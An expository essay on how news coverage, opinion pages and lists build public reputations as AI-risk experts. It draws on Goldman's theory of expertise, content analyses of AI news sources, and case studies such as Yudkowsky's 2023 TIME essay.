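# How the news media, influence lists and podcasts make people into experts on AI risk

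## What does it mean for the media to make someone an expert on AI risk?

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, such as mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Researchers have argued for many years about how large that chance is, and since 2023 newspapers, magazines and podcasts have brought the argument to the general public. Most people cannot check the argument themselves. They hear from the people editors, producers and podcast hosts pick, and may come to see those people as experts simply because they hear from them often.

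Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, also a computer scientist and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts it at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses this pair to show how far apart specialists stand. Both men can give technical reasons for their estimates, but a lay reader has no means of testing them.

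A person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is informally called their p(doom). People differ on the outcome and the period they mean. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, wrote in 2023 that he saw about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, gave a figure of more than 50% based on his own impression, and 10–20% after allowing for what other people think. Putting the numbers on one scale hides these distinctions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a range from LeCun at 0%, through Hinton and Christiano at about 50%, to Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at almost 100%.

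Hinton and Yampolskiy are alarmed experts, meaning people with relevant credentials who think the chance of catastrophe is high enough to demand urgent action. LeCun is a skeptical expert, meaning someone with relevant credentials who thinks the chance is negligible or the case for it is badly supported. Present-harms critics object that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already does. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Someone can hold that view without having a p(doom), so a debate between an alarmed expert and a skeptic may leave it out.

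### Reputation and competence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguished being an expert from having a reputation as one. He defined an expert as someone with a substantial stock of true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and the skill to apply them to new questions. A "reputational expert" is anyone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. Competence similarly means knowing the relevant facts and methods and judging questions in the subject more accurately than others do. A media-made reputation is one that comes from media visibility, meaning how often and how prominently outlets quote, publish, list or interview a person.

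Goldman also allowed for a weaker sense of "expert", in which someone knows the evidence on a question thoroughly, and knows what the leading people in the field make of it, but may still give the wrong answer. Nobody can yet show who has the right answer about AI catastrophe, so often the most anyone can establish about a commentator is that they know the evidence.

A person can be competent without being known to the public. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes neonatal intensive care nurses who could spot a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but by going through particular cases with them, researchers identified cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

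Kahneman and Klein retell a story about the opposite case, an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and the patients fell ill because he didn't wash his hands between them. Anyone who counted his correct predictions would have thought he was a superb diagnostician.

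Neither story involves a journalist, but in both, an outsider who went by standing or apparent success would have misjudged who knew what. *Expertise and Society*, an essay on a philosophy blog, compares the competent person whom nobody believes to Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth. The essay calls the reverse case, in which people accept someone who lacks the competence, perhaps even worse.

### Four questions under one name

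"Expert on AI risk" suggests a single subject. The phrase covers at least four questions, and they call for different knowledge.

- How do current systems work? Competence here means being able to build, train and test models, and to explain why they fail. Experiments give answers within days or weeks.
- How fast will they improve? This is forecasting. It takes knowledge of trends in computing power, money and test scores, together with a habit of making dated predictions and checking them afterwards.
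- Can people keep much more capable systems under control? A competent judge knows the arguments for and against, the experiments on existing models, and how far results on those models are likely to hold for later ones.
- What should governments do? The relevant knowledge is of law, economics and how regulators behave in practice. Part of the question is also about values, since technical skill does not tell anyone how much risk a society ought to accept.

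Field's survey gives some evidence that people can know about one question without knowing about another. The 111 respondents were mostly academic researchers in machine learning, the method behind current AI, and all had some familiarity with machine-learning algorithms. Yet 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, and it is central to the case for alarm. Safety researchers, in turn, were somewhat less familiar with harder machine-learning concepts.

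Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, but the evidence for this is weak. Knowing the term correlated only weakly with rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated (a coefficient of 0.23), and the correlation may arise because people who already worry about catastrophe have more reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents short passages to read, including an alarmed one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, their opinions barely changed. Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, and the few safety researchers among them came mostly from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey. The split in knowledge is better supported than Field's explanation of who is skeptical and why.

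Skill at forecasting in general does not make someone an expert on AI risk either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them specialists and some "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate.

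Kahneman and Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at detecting fraud. Professionals have trouble seeing where their own skill ends, and so do the people watching them. A researcher who has built famous systems may therefore answer a question about treaties as fluently as one about training methods, and an interviewer has little basis for judging which answer reflects expertise.

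### Why catastrophe forecasts give so little feedback

Kahneman and Klein argue that to acquire skilled judgment, people need a setting regular enough to offer reliable cues and plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. They were writing about intuition, whereas most forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on explicit argument. But people who reason step by step also need to find out which steps lead to error.

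Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. Over a year they can check their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. If they are well calibrated, it rains on about seven in ten of the days when they gave a 70% chance of rain. Even so, they forecast hail less well than temperature and ordinary rain.

Surgery offers similar feedback. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a study in which twenty American surgeons each submitted a video of one weight-loss operation, and at least ten other surgeons rated the skill shown in each video. Patients' records supported the ratings. According to *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, complications occurred in 5.2% of cases for surgeons with high ratings and 14.5% for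 those with low ratings.

Nothing comparable exists for a p(doom). The event would happen once, and if it were extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The fact that it hasn't happened yet tells us little about which forecasts are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of catastrophe over the next hundred years and another gives 20%, and both spread the risk evenly over the period. The first then expects a decade without catastrophe with a probability of about 99.5%, and the second with about 97.8%. An observer who began by trusting them equally should, after ten years without catastrophe, put the probability that the 5% forecaster has the better model at about 50.4%. If two weather forecasters instead gave 70% and 30% for rain tomorrow and it rained, the same observer should move from 50% to 70% in favor of the first.

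A few years without a catastrophe count more against commentators who name a near date or a very high figure, but most statements of p(doom) give no date.

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether accuracy on short-run questions could serve as a substitute, once 38 of the 172 questions in its forecasting tournament had come due. It found no meaningful correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. Kahneman and Klein are even more pessimistic about forecasts of large historical events, partly because the specialists the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied did no better than newspaper readers at long-range political prediction.

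A surgeon's results affect the surgeon's reputation, but this kind of correction is mostly missing for commentators on AI risk. They can be wrong about catastrophe for a whole career without losing standing, and may not gain any by being right.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when two supposed experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

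Hearing two speakers argue gives a layperson only limited help in judging who knows more, because many of the premises take specialist knowledge to assess. A listener can still notice when one speaker answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, which Goldman considers a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He warns against giving too much weight to quick, smooth replies, because practised debaters can learn to produce them without knowing the subject. A second-hand account in the popular press may not allow even this comparison, since it may report little beyond the speakers' conclusions.

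Agreement looks like simple counting, and Goldman shows why it isn't. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Learning that she believes it should double the odds a listener gives it. When a second expert, X's colleague Y, then agrees with X about the claim H, the odds change by a further factor:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

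If Y is just as reliable and worked the matter out independently, the factor is two again and the odds have risen fourfold. If Y repeats whatever X believes, both probabilities are one, the factor is one, and the listener learns nothing from Y. The same is true of a thousand followers who repeat what their guru believes. It is also true if Y copies X only some of the time, as long as Y is as likely to copy a false belief as a true one.

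Appraisals come from what Goldman calls "meta-experts", people who are able to judge the experts. A doctorate or a professional licence is a lasting appraisal, since examiners grant it after testing the candidate. It certifies only what they tested, so a degree in computer science is little evidence of skill in judging treaties.

Evidence of an expert's interests is often the easiest kind to find. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, a skeptic may hold shares in a company that regulation would slow down, an alarmed expert may run an organisation whose donors give because they are afraid, and a critic focused on present harms may compete with both for grants. Some interests are hard to interpret. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports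 that the company heads Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk give figures of roughly 10–25% while they continue to build the technology. A listener might take this as an admission against their own interests, or as advertising for how powerful the product is.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence. A layperson who can't work out when the next eclipse will happen can still see on the day who predicted it correctly. Laypeople may never get a usable check like this on predictions of AI catastrophe, so they have to rely mostly on the other four kinds of evidence.

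### Where visibility comes in

Media visibility is not on the list, but readers tend to treat it as though it were, usually by mistaking it for agreement or appraisal. Twenty programmes that interview the same commentator look like twenty informed endorsements, but by Goldman's formula they count as roughly one if each producer found the name in earlier coverage. An invitation can also feel like a credential, as if somebody competent must have checked the guest's expertise. But it is evidence of competence only if the person who sent it was more likely to invite a competent guest than an incompetent one. Some journalists do choose this carefully. A science reporter who rings five specialists before deciding whom to quote has done some of the checking that readers would otherwise have to do themselves.

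How strongly visibility indicates expertise therefore depends on the gatekeepers, the editors, reporters, producers, list-makers and hosts who decide whom the public hears. A reporter on deadline needs a source who answers the phone, has a self-explanatory title and can make the point in a sentence. An opinion editor wants a definite thesis tied to the week's news, from an author whose name or job gives people a reason to read it. List-makers need names from several walks of life and a short story about each. The host of a long podcast needs someone who can hold an audience for two or three hours. Competence helps people meet all of these needs, but someone fluent and available can often meet them without it.

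## Whom do news stories about AI quote?

A news story usually names the people its reporter relied on, whom journalists call sources. Researchers study who these sources are through content analysis, coding a sample of articles by fixed rules and counting the results. Teams in several countries have done this for AI coverage since 2018, and most found that people from technology companies appear more often than any other group outside journalism.

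The percentages are hard to compare because the teams counted different things. Some counted the people quoted, some counted articles with at least one company source, and some counted every name in the text. The figures are also old. The newest count of quoted people covers January to March 2024, well before a widely reported resignation in September 2026.

### British news in 2018

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, examined eight months of AI reporting by six mainstream UK outlets. In nearly 60% of the articles, the peg, or the event that prompted the story, was a company's new product, announcement or initiative. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots, according to the institute's news release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and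 industry sources*. Elon Musk came up in 12% of the articles.

Industry supplied 33% of the sources, nearly twice the academic share and six times the government share. Most industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. In the news release, the 33% is a share of articles, but the institute's researchers later described it as a share of "unique sources", with academics at 17%. By the later measure, industry was the largest group but not a majority.

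### Which academics get into the news

A year later, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) looked more closely at the academics. Researchers used Google Scholar profiles to find the 150 most cited AI academics in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US. A citation is a reference to someone's work in another publication, so the total shows roughly how much other researchers use that work. The team then searched coverage from September 1980 to September 2019 in 34 British and 80 American outlets for each name together with words related to AI.

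In the British group, the ten academics with the most press mentions had 76.9% of all mentions but only 9.1% of the citations. In the American group, the top ten had 70% of the mentions and 7.9% of the citations. The ten most cited academics in each group had 27.4% of the citations but 7.5% of the press mentions in the UK, and 20.2% of the citations but 3.6% of the mentions in the US. More than half of the academics in each country had no press mentions. In a statistical model, citations and press mentions were not significantly related.

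Everyone in the sample was already among the most cited academics in the country, and within that group, further citations did little to explain who became known to the public. This doesn't mean that reporters ignore scientific standing, because the sample can't show whether they prefer such academics to little-known researchers. Citations also don't measure competence on AI risk, since a scholar may owe thousands of them to a method for recognising images.

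A tie to a company explained much more. The 49 academics who had one made up 16% of the sample but received 64.8% of the mentions. On average, they got about eight times as many mentions as the others in the UK and eleven times as many in the US. After adjusting for other characteristics such as gender and career length, the researchers estimated the gap at about 35 times in the UK and 21 times in the US, though with a great deal of uncertainty. The cause could run in either direction, because companies promote their own scientists to the press but also hire scientists who are already famous.

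Of the twelve academics with more than 30 mentions, nine had strong industry ties, and two were philosophers rather than computer scientists. Women made up 6% of the sample and had 6.7% of the mentions overall, but their share was much higher among the American mentions (11.4%, for eight women) than among the British ones (1.4%, for ten women).

### Names in Canadian and Chilean newspapers

Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, in *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), studied 7,244 articles on AI published from 2012 to 2021 in five Canadian publications, including the *Globe and Mail* and *La Presse*. They used software to pick out the names of people and organisations, and interviewed 14 journalists. Computer scientists working on AI were the most prominent specialists. Geoffrey Hinton appeared more often in the English-language papers, and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal pioneer of the methods behind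 current AI, in the French-language ones. No researcher from the critical study of AI appeared more than 40 times.

The coverage was mostly about business. In the French-language papers, nearly 45% of it ran in the business pages. One journalist told the team that stories presented new technologies with a "wow" tone 90% of the time.

Much of Bengio and Hinton's early visibility came from stories about research and investment, which probably helped make them familiar names in Canada before the public knew them for their warnings. That visibility also gets them heard when they talk about catastrophe. Some people in Canada's AI sector now complain that the two men use their prominence almost solely to preach existential danger, according to an article in The Logic, a Canadian business publication.

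*From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism* (Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 7,000 articles published in four Chilean newspapers between 2008 and 2023, using lists of actors and critical issues to search the text. International actors, mostly American technology companies, were highly visible, and the articles seldom mentioned critical issues. The results depend heavily on *El Mercurio* because the database had no articles from the other three newspapers before December 2019.

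### *The New York Times* in early 2024

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) sampled *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024 and sorted the people in them by sector. Of those quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology and 6% in civil society organisations, the latter figure coming from *Selective Perspectives*, the report behind Barakat's article. The remaining 27% came from government, universities and elsewhere. Of all the people mentioned, 61% worked in commercial technology and 3.5% in civil society.

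The 67% is about double the British figure for 2018, but the two studies covered different newspapers in different countries, so the difference doesn't show that industry's share doubled. The *Times* sample also included stories that had little to do with AI research, such as one about the dismissal of a lawsuit by Musk's company X against a group studying online hate.

Barakat also noticed that several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". The articles tended to present academics and campaigners as skeptics or contrarians, regardless of what they said.

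A person's employer tells us little about their view of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both think the risk is substantial, count as industry sources, and so does Yann LeCun, a skeptic who was then at Meta.

### Newer studies of older articles

Two studies were published in 2025 and 2026 but cover articles from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They are useful mainly for showing how much the results depend on the coding rule.

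For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. An article counted once for each type of source it used. Someone from a company appeared as a source in 155 articles (75%), experts without a company post in 134, politicians or officials in 35, former company employees in 32, and activists in 8.

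These figures suggest a more mixed picture than Barakat's, because a story that quotes one executive and three independent scientists counts once for each group. Tone also varied with the mix of sources. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% stressed benefits over costs, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as having a stake if they were describing systems they had developed.

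The sources may not have caused the tone, since a reporter who plans to write an admiring piece about a product will naturally call the people who made it. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake, 21% still gave more weight to costs than to benefits, and a close reading showed that the journalists had added their own criticism.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) draws on 2,594 articles published in eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers from November 2020 to November 2022. Human coders marked each interpretation of AI in the 1,588 articles that offered any, and noted who made it. Journalists made 62.6% of the interpretations, people from business 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Excluding those by journalists, people from business made about 36% and scientists about 31%,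 a much narrower lead for business than in the British study.

The team then used software to find the names that were grammatical subjects of sentences. Politicians came first by this method, with 32.8%, and journalists fell to 14.6%. The software counted a minister who did something in a story as a voice in the debate, even if the story didn't report the minister's views. It also missed most journalists, who rarely write about themselves by name. Name counts like the Canadian one have the same weakness, because they measure who was prominent in the coverage and not who got to explain AI to the reader.

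### How much coverage is about catastrophe?

All of these studies cover AI news in general, and most AI news has little to do with catastrophe. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) give the best estimate of how much of it is about catastrophe. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, they found 16,312 that reported at least one negative effect of AI, and sorted those effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

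| Category of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (such as job losses and political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance on AI) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as abusive images) | 8.3% |
| Existential (such as extinction and loss of control) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential share comes to about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles the team gathered. The existential share was somewhat higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

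The figure is approximate. In a test on 1,060 effects that people had already coded, GPT-4o put 14.6% into a plainly wrong category. Paywalls and dead links kept the team from reading nearly three-quarters of the articles on its list, so the sample leans towards free news sites. The team counted risks, not sources, so its results don't show whether an article about extinction quoted an alarmed expert, a skeptic or nobody.

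The choice of categories also affects how much coverage appears to be about extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, covered six countries and had no separate existential category. It put extinction under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", along with complaints that a chatbot's guardrails break easily. In the US, 20% of the articles reporting harm fell into this category, but treating that figure as the share of coverage about extinction would greatly overstate it. Within the category, left-leaning American outlets wrote more about systems that work badly, and right-leaning ones wrote more about mass harm or loss of control.

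Talk of AI catastrophe can appear in many newspapers even if few articles mention it. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change in all three. Vicsek and colleagues found that only a few of the articles they studied, most of which predate the public excitement over chatbots, mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

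### Why reporters go back to the same people

Reporters can end up quoting companies without favouring them, because a company announcement gives them something new to write about and the press release usually includes a quotation. One British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute's researchers that at least one email mentioning AI probably arrived every day. Some of the journalists they interviewed strongly denied writing stories from press releases, but others said they did it regularly. Universities have press offices too, but many can't match the effort companies put in.

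The speed of news coverage makes this worse. In SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* (2026), the journalism professor Marisa Porto says that newsrooms reward what is new and seldom check later whether a product worked or people adopted it. A reporter writing a follow-up story would have good reason to call users, independent testers and people the product had harmed. Without that story, those people may never appear in the coverage.

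Journalists on deadline also favour sources who have been useful before, because finding a new one takes time and the person may say nothing quotable. One journalist told the Reuters Institute that reporters, particularly in broadcasting, find someone with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, then stick with that person for perhaps too long. Some reporters also take quotations from other outlets' stories, which one tabloid journalist thought came close to stealing. A single interview can therefore lead to several articles that together amount to only one endorsement.

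Reporters also follow each other's choice of subject. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* told SAN about a "swarming effect", in which journalists see a topic all over their social media feeds and feel that the whole world is talking about it.

Many people also believe that those who build a technology understand it best. Barakat found that the experts whom the *Times* quoted on what a technology could do were typically company insiders. Quoting insiders on that question is often sensible, since the engineers who trained a model know things about it that nobody outside the company can check. That knowledge doesn't give them the same advantage on what governments should do. The belief also fits the British coverage of 2018 poorly, because the industry sources there were mostly executives, who may never have trained a model.

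Finally, not every reporter can judge who knows about AI. Brennen pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting at British news organisations. A generalist who has to find an AI expert within hours may have little to go on except a job title and a well-known employer.

### Can industry and alarmed voices both dominate?

Media researchers mostly complain that industry leads AI coverage, while other critics complain that warnings of extinction do. Nielsen discusses both views in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (2024). He cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has documented journalism that emphasizes extinction and draws attention away from present harms. He also reports that many technologists complain in private about relentlessly negative stories and an obsession with "killer robots". Nielsen sides with the media researchers,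 partly because Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found that coverage was largely positive and mostly treated AI as an economic subject.

Both complaints could be accurate, because one is about all AI coverage and the other applies to a small part of it. If 1,000 articles about AI quoted three people each, there would be 3,000 quotations. If 28 of the articles discussed existential risk, about the proportion in the 27-country study, they would contain 84 of those quotations. Even if all 84 came from alarmed experts, they would make up less than 3% of the total, and company sources could still be the largest group overall.

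Counts from several countries support the claim about industry, at least up to early 2024, but the claim about alarmed voices rests mostly on examples. None of these studies counted how many alarmed experts, skeptics and critics focused on present harms the stories about catastrophe quoted. Industry and alarmed voices also overlap, so a news story that quotes Amodei warning about catastrophe supports both claims.

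Prominence may explain some of the disagreement. A content analysis normally gives a front-page story about human extinction the same weight as a short item about a new phone. Readers give the front-page story more weight, so they may remember extinction as a larger share of the coverage than it was.

Present-harms critics also have a complaint, which the figures partly support. The articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded gave a fair amount of space to the harms these critics care about, but seldom quoted campaigners. About a quarter of the articles, some 50, raised bias, marginalisation or inequality, but only 8 cited an activist. Some critics do appear in other categories. For example, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her, fits the category of former employees.

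### What the counts leave out

None of these studies checked whether the people in the news were right, or whether they were good choices for the question at hand. A 67% share for industry would be unremarkable if most of the quotations explained what a new product does, but much more troubling if they were about whether the government should regulate it. A count by employer doesn't distinguish between these cases. There is also no agreed correct share for each group. Even an equal number of alarmed and skeptical sources could be false balance if expert opinion isn't evenly divided.

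Counting the quotations in news stories is getting easier. A team writing in the Columbia Journalism Review tested seven AI models on extracting quotations from *New York Times* and Associated Press articles, and found that they did surprisingly well. Judging a reporter's choice of sources would also require a record of which question each person was answering and what that person had done to be able to answer it.

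## What does an opinion article do for its author's standing?

An opinion article, or op-ed, lets someone from outside a newspaper or magazine argue at length and under their own name, whereas a person quoted in a news story gets a sentence or two chosen by the reporter. The op-ed also comes with a short note explaining who the writer is, which is the only evidence of the writer's expertise that many readers will see.

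An opinion article on AI risk can persuade readers, and it can make its author known as someone to ask about the subject. Researchers have measured the first effect in experiments. The only evidence for the second comes from individual cases, where it is easy to assume wrongly that an article caused what followed it.

### How opinion pages choose

Opinion editors, like reporters, want a news peg. A single day can decide whether they accept a piece, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tips for Writing Opinion Editorials*. The Washington Examiner asks contributors to explain in a cover letter why their thesis matters to the news cycle. Because an AI catastrophe hasn't happened, people writing about the risk wait for news such as a new model, an open letter or a resignation. This favors specialists who have thought about a question for years and can write it up in an evening over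 those who want a month to test the new model first.

Editors also want a strong thesis. Georgetown University Library tells its faculty that one editor checks whether the author can sum up the position in ten words or fewer. The library also says that John Timpane, a former commentary editor at the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, was most likely to publish three kinds of op-ed, one of which was predictions and warnings. An alarmed expert already has such a thesis. A researcher who puts the risk at somewhere between 1% and 20%, depending on what companies do, has a harder time producing one, although someone unsure of the probability can still argue firmly for a particular law.

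Skeptics face a different obstacle at The New York Times. *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays*, which gives the paper's current rules, discourages essays that mainly respond to other opinion pieces and directs their writers to the letters page. A skeptic who mainly wants to rebut a recent alarming essay therefore needs to frame the piece differently or send a letter.

The third test is who the author is. The *Times* asks contributors what professional or personal background connects them to their argument, which gives little-known researchers a chance to show relevant work. Fame can matter more than relevant work. *The Economist* rarely names its writers, but it named Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote the bestseller *Sapiens*, on his essay about the invasion of Ukraine. A columnist noted this exception in Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023) and wrote that when Harari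 speaks "it is as if the world's conscience is speaking".

Money and staff also help people get op-eds published. In Washington, the going rate for ghost-writing an op-ed and placing it in a newspaper was $5,000 to $25,000, according to inquiries by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby for *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018). Scholars at the Cato Institute, a think tank, published 944 op-eds in 2015, 73 of them in top-ten newspapers. A byline can therefore reflect a press office's work as well as the author's knowledge.

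Finally, the argument has to be short. The *Times* usually wants 800 to 1,200 words and the *Examiner* about 600. *Writing for Newspaper Op-Ed Pages*, from National Academies Press, says editors will reject anything in the style of a professional journal. The limit favors people who can explain things plainly, a skill that often goes with understanding. But the case for or against an AI catastrophe has several disputed steps, and 800 words leave room to state them, not to defend them.

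The *Times* checks facts and requires authors to supply a source for each factual assertion. A checker can confirm what a survey found or when a law passed, but not whether AI will kill everyone, so publication is weak evidence for an essay's forecast on that question.

### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

On March 29, 2023, an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The same day, TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, in which Yudkowsky (2023) argued that the letter asked for far too little. He wrote that under present conditions, building an AI much smarter than people would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He argued that nobody knew how to make such a system care about human life, and that nobody would survive a failed first attempt to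 try again.

He wanted governments to stop large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, with no exception for their own militaries. They should track every chip sold, shut down the big clusters of computer chips, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data center, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

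The essay had an ideal news peg and a thesis that could be stated in well under ten words, though it ran to about twice the usual length. TIME's note introduced Yudkowsky as a decision theorist who had worked since 2001 on aligning AI with human interests and was "widely regarded as a founder of the field". He had no university degree, so his standing came from colleagues and readers in a small community that he had helped to create. Outside that community, two readers who commented on an article attacking his essay remembered his name from his Harry Potter fan fiction.

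The essay came up at the White House press briefing the next day. According to the official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023), a reporter first brought up the open letter, which he attributed to a thousand "of the world's smartest people", and asked whether the government would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to a blueprint for AI rights the administration had published the previous October. The reporter then quoted "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" as predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People laughed. Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery and repeated that a comprehensive process was in place.

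The reporter, Peter Doocy of Fox News, called Yudkowsky an expert but never named him, so viewers could not check what he was an expert in. The network's written story, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, did name him. Business Insider also wrote a story about the essay, presenting him as an AI researcher who had warned about the technology since the early 2000s.

In September 2023 TIME included Yudkowsky in its list of influential people in AI. Jacobs (2023), the magazine's editor in chief, introduced the list in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* and wrote that Yudkowsky's essay had "prompted discussion" in the briefing room about the administration's plan on AI. This gives the essay slightly too much credit, because the open letter had already prompted the question about regulation, and Jean-Pierre's answer to the second question added nothing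 about policy. Jacobs also called Yudkowsky an "AI safety advocate", a more modest description than the one TIME had printed in March.

The essay clearly caused some of this attention, because Doocy quoted it and other outlets wrote about it. Its effect on Yudkowsky's later prominence is much less certain. Lex Fridman's podcast released a long interview with him on March 30, too soon for the essay to be a likely reason for the invitation. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and in May hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Editors and producers would have wanted people to discuss the subject anyway, and Yudkowsky had been writing about it for two decades.

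Publication also had drawbacks for Yudkowsky. Some readers took the passage on nuclear risk as a call for nuclear strikes, and within two days he was explaining that he meant accepting the risk that another country would start a nuclear exchange. Yann LeCun called such rhetoric "dangerous and unethical". Attacks like this also spread an author's name, so a person can become much better known without persuading specialists.

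### Three authors known for other work

*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023) appeared in *The New York Times* five days before Yudkowsky's essay. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had founded the Center for Humane Technology, known for its criticism of social media. The three argued that AI had mastered language, which they called the "operating system of human culture", and could use it to manipulate politics, religion and personal relationships. They asked world leaders to gain time to strengthen institutions but did not propose a particular law or treaty.

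Harari was already famous when he published his essay with Harris and Raskin. *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'* (Mollman, 2023) covered it in *Fortune* the same day, under a headline that credited the essay to the "Sapiens" author and left out Harris and Raskin. The essay extended Harari's very large reputation to a new subject, whereas Yudkowsky's essay made someone known in a small field known to a wide public.

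A historian of shared myths and two critics of social media have relevant things to say about the parts of that subject that involve persuasion and culture. But they opened with extinction, where they relied on other people's judgment. They asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane when half the engineers who built it thought there was a 10% chance of a crash. They then reported that half of more than 700 AI researchers surveyed in 2022 put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more.

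AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had asked only some of the researchers the question behind this figure, and fewer than a quarter of the 700 answered it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who agreed with parts of the essay, objected more fundamentally that engineers estimate the safety of a flight from well-understood physics and plenty of data, while the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers". That is too harsh if it means the researchers had no reasons, but he was right that the two kinds of estimate don't deserve the same trust.

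The *Stuff* columnist repeated the survey claim three weeks later, right after praising Harari. Goldman's reasoning about experts who copy each other implies that the claim still had only one source, though a reader who saw it in both places might have counted two.

### Skeptics and present-harms critics

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave humans and other animals a survival instinct, they said, but AI systems did not evolve that way and need not have one. The article could have added very little to LeCun's standing, because he already led AI research at Facebook and had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, that same year.

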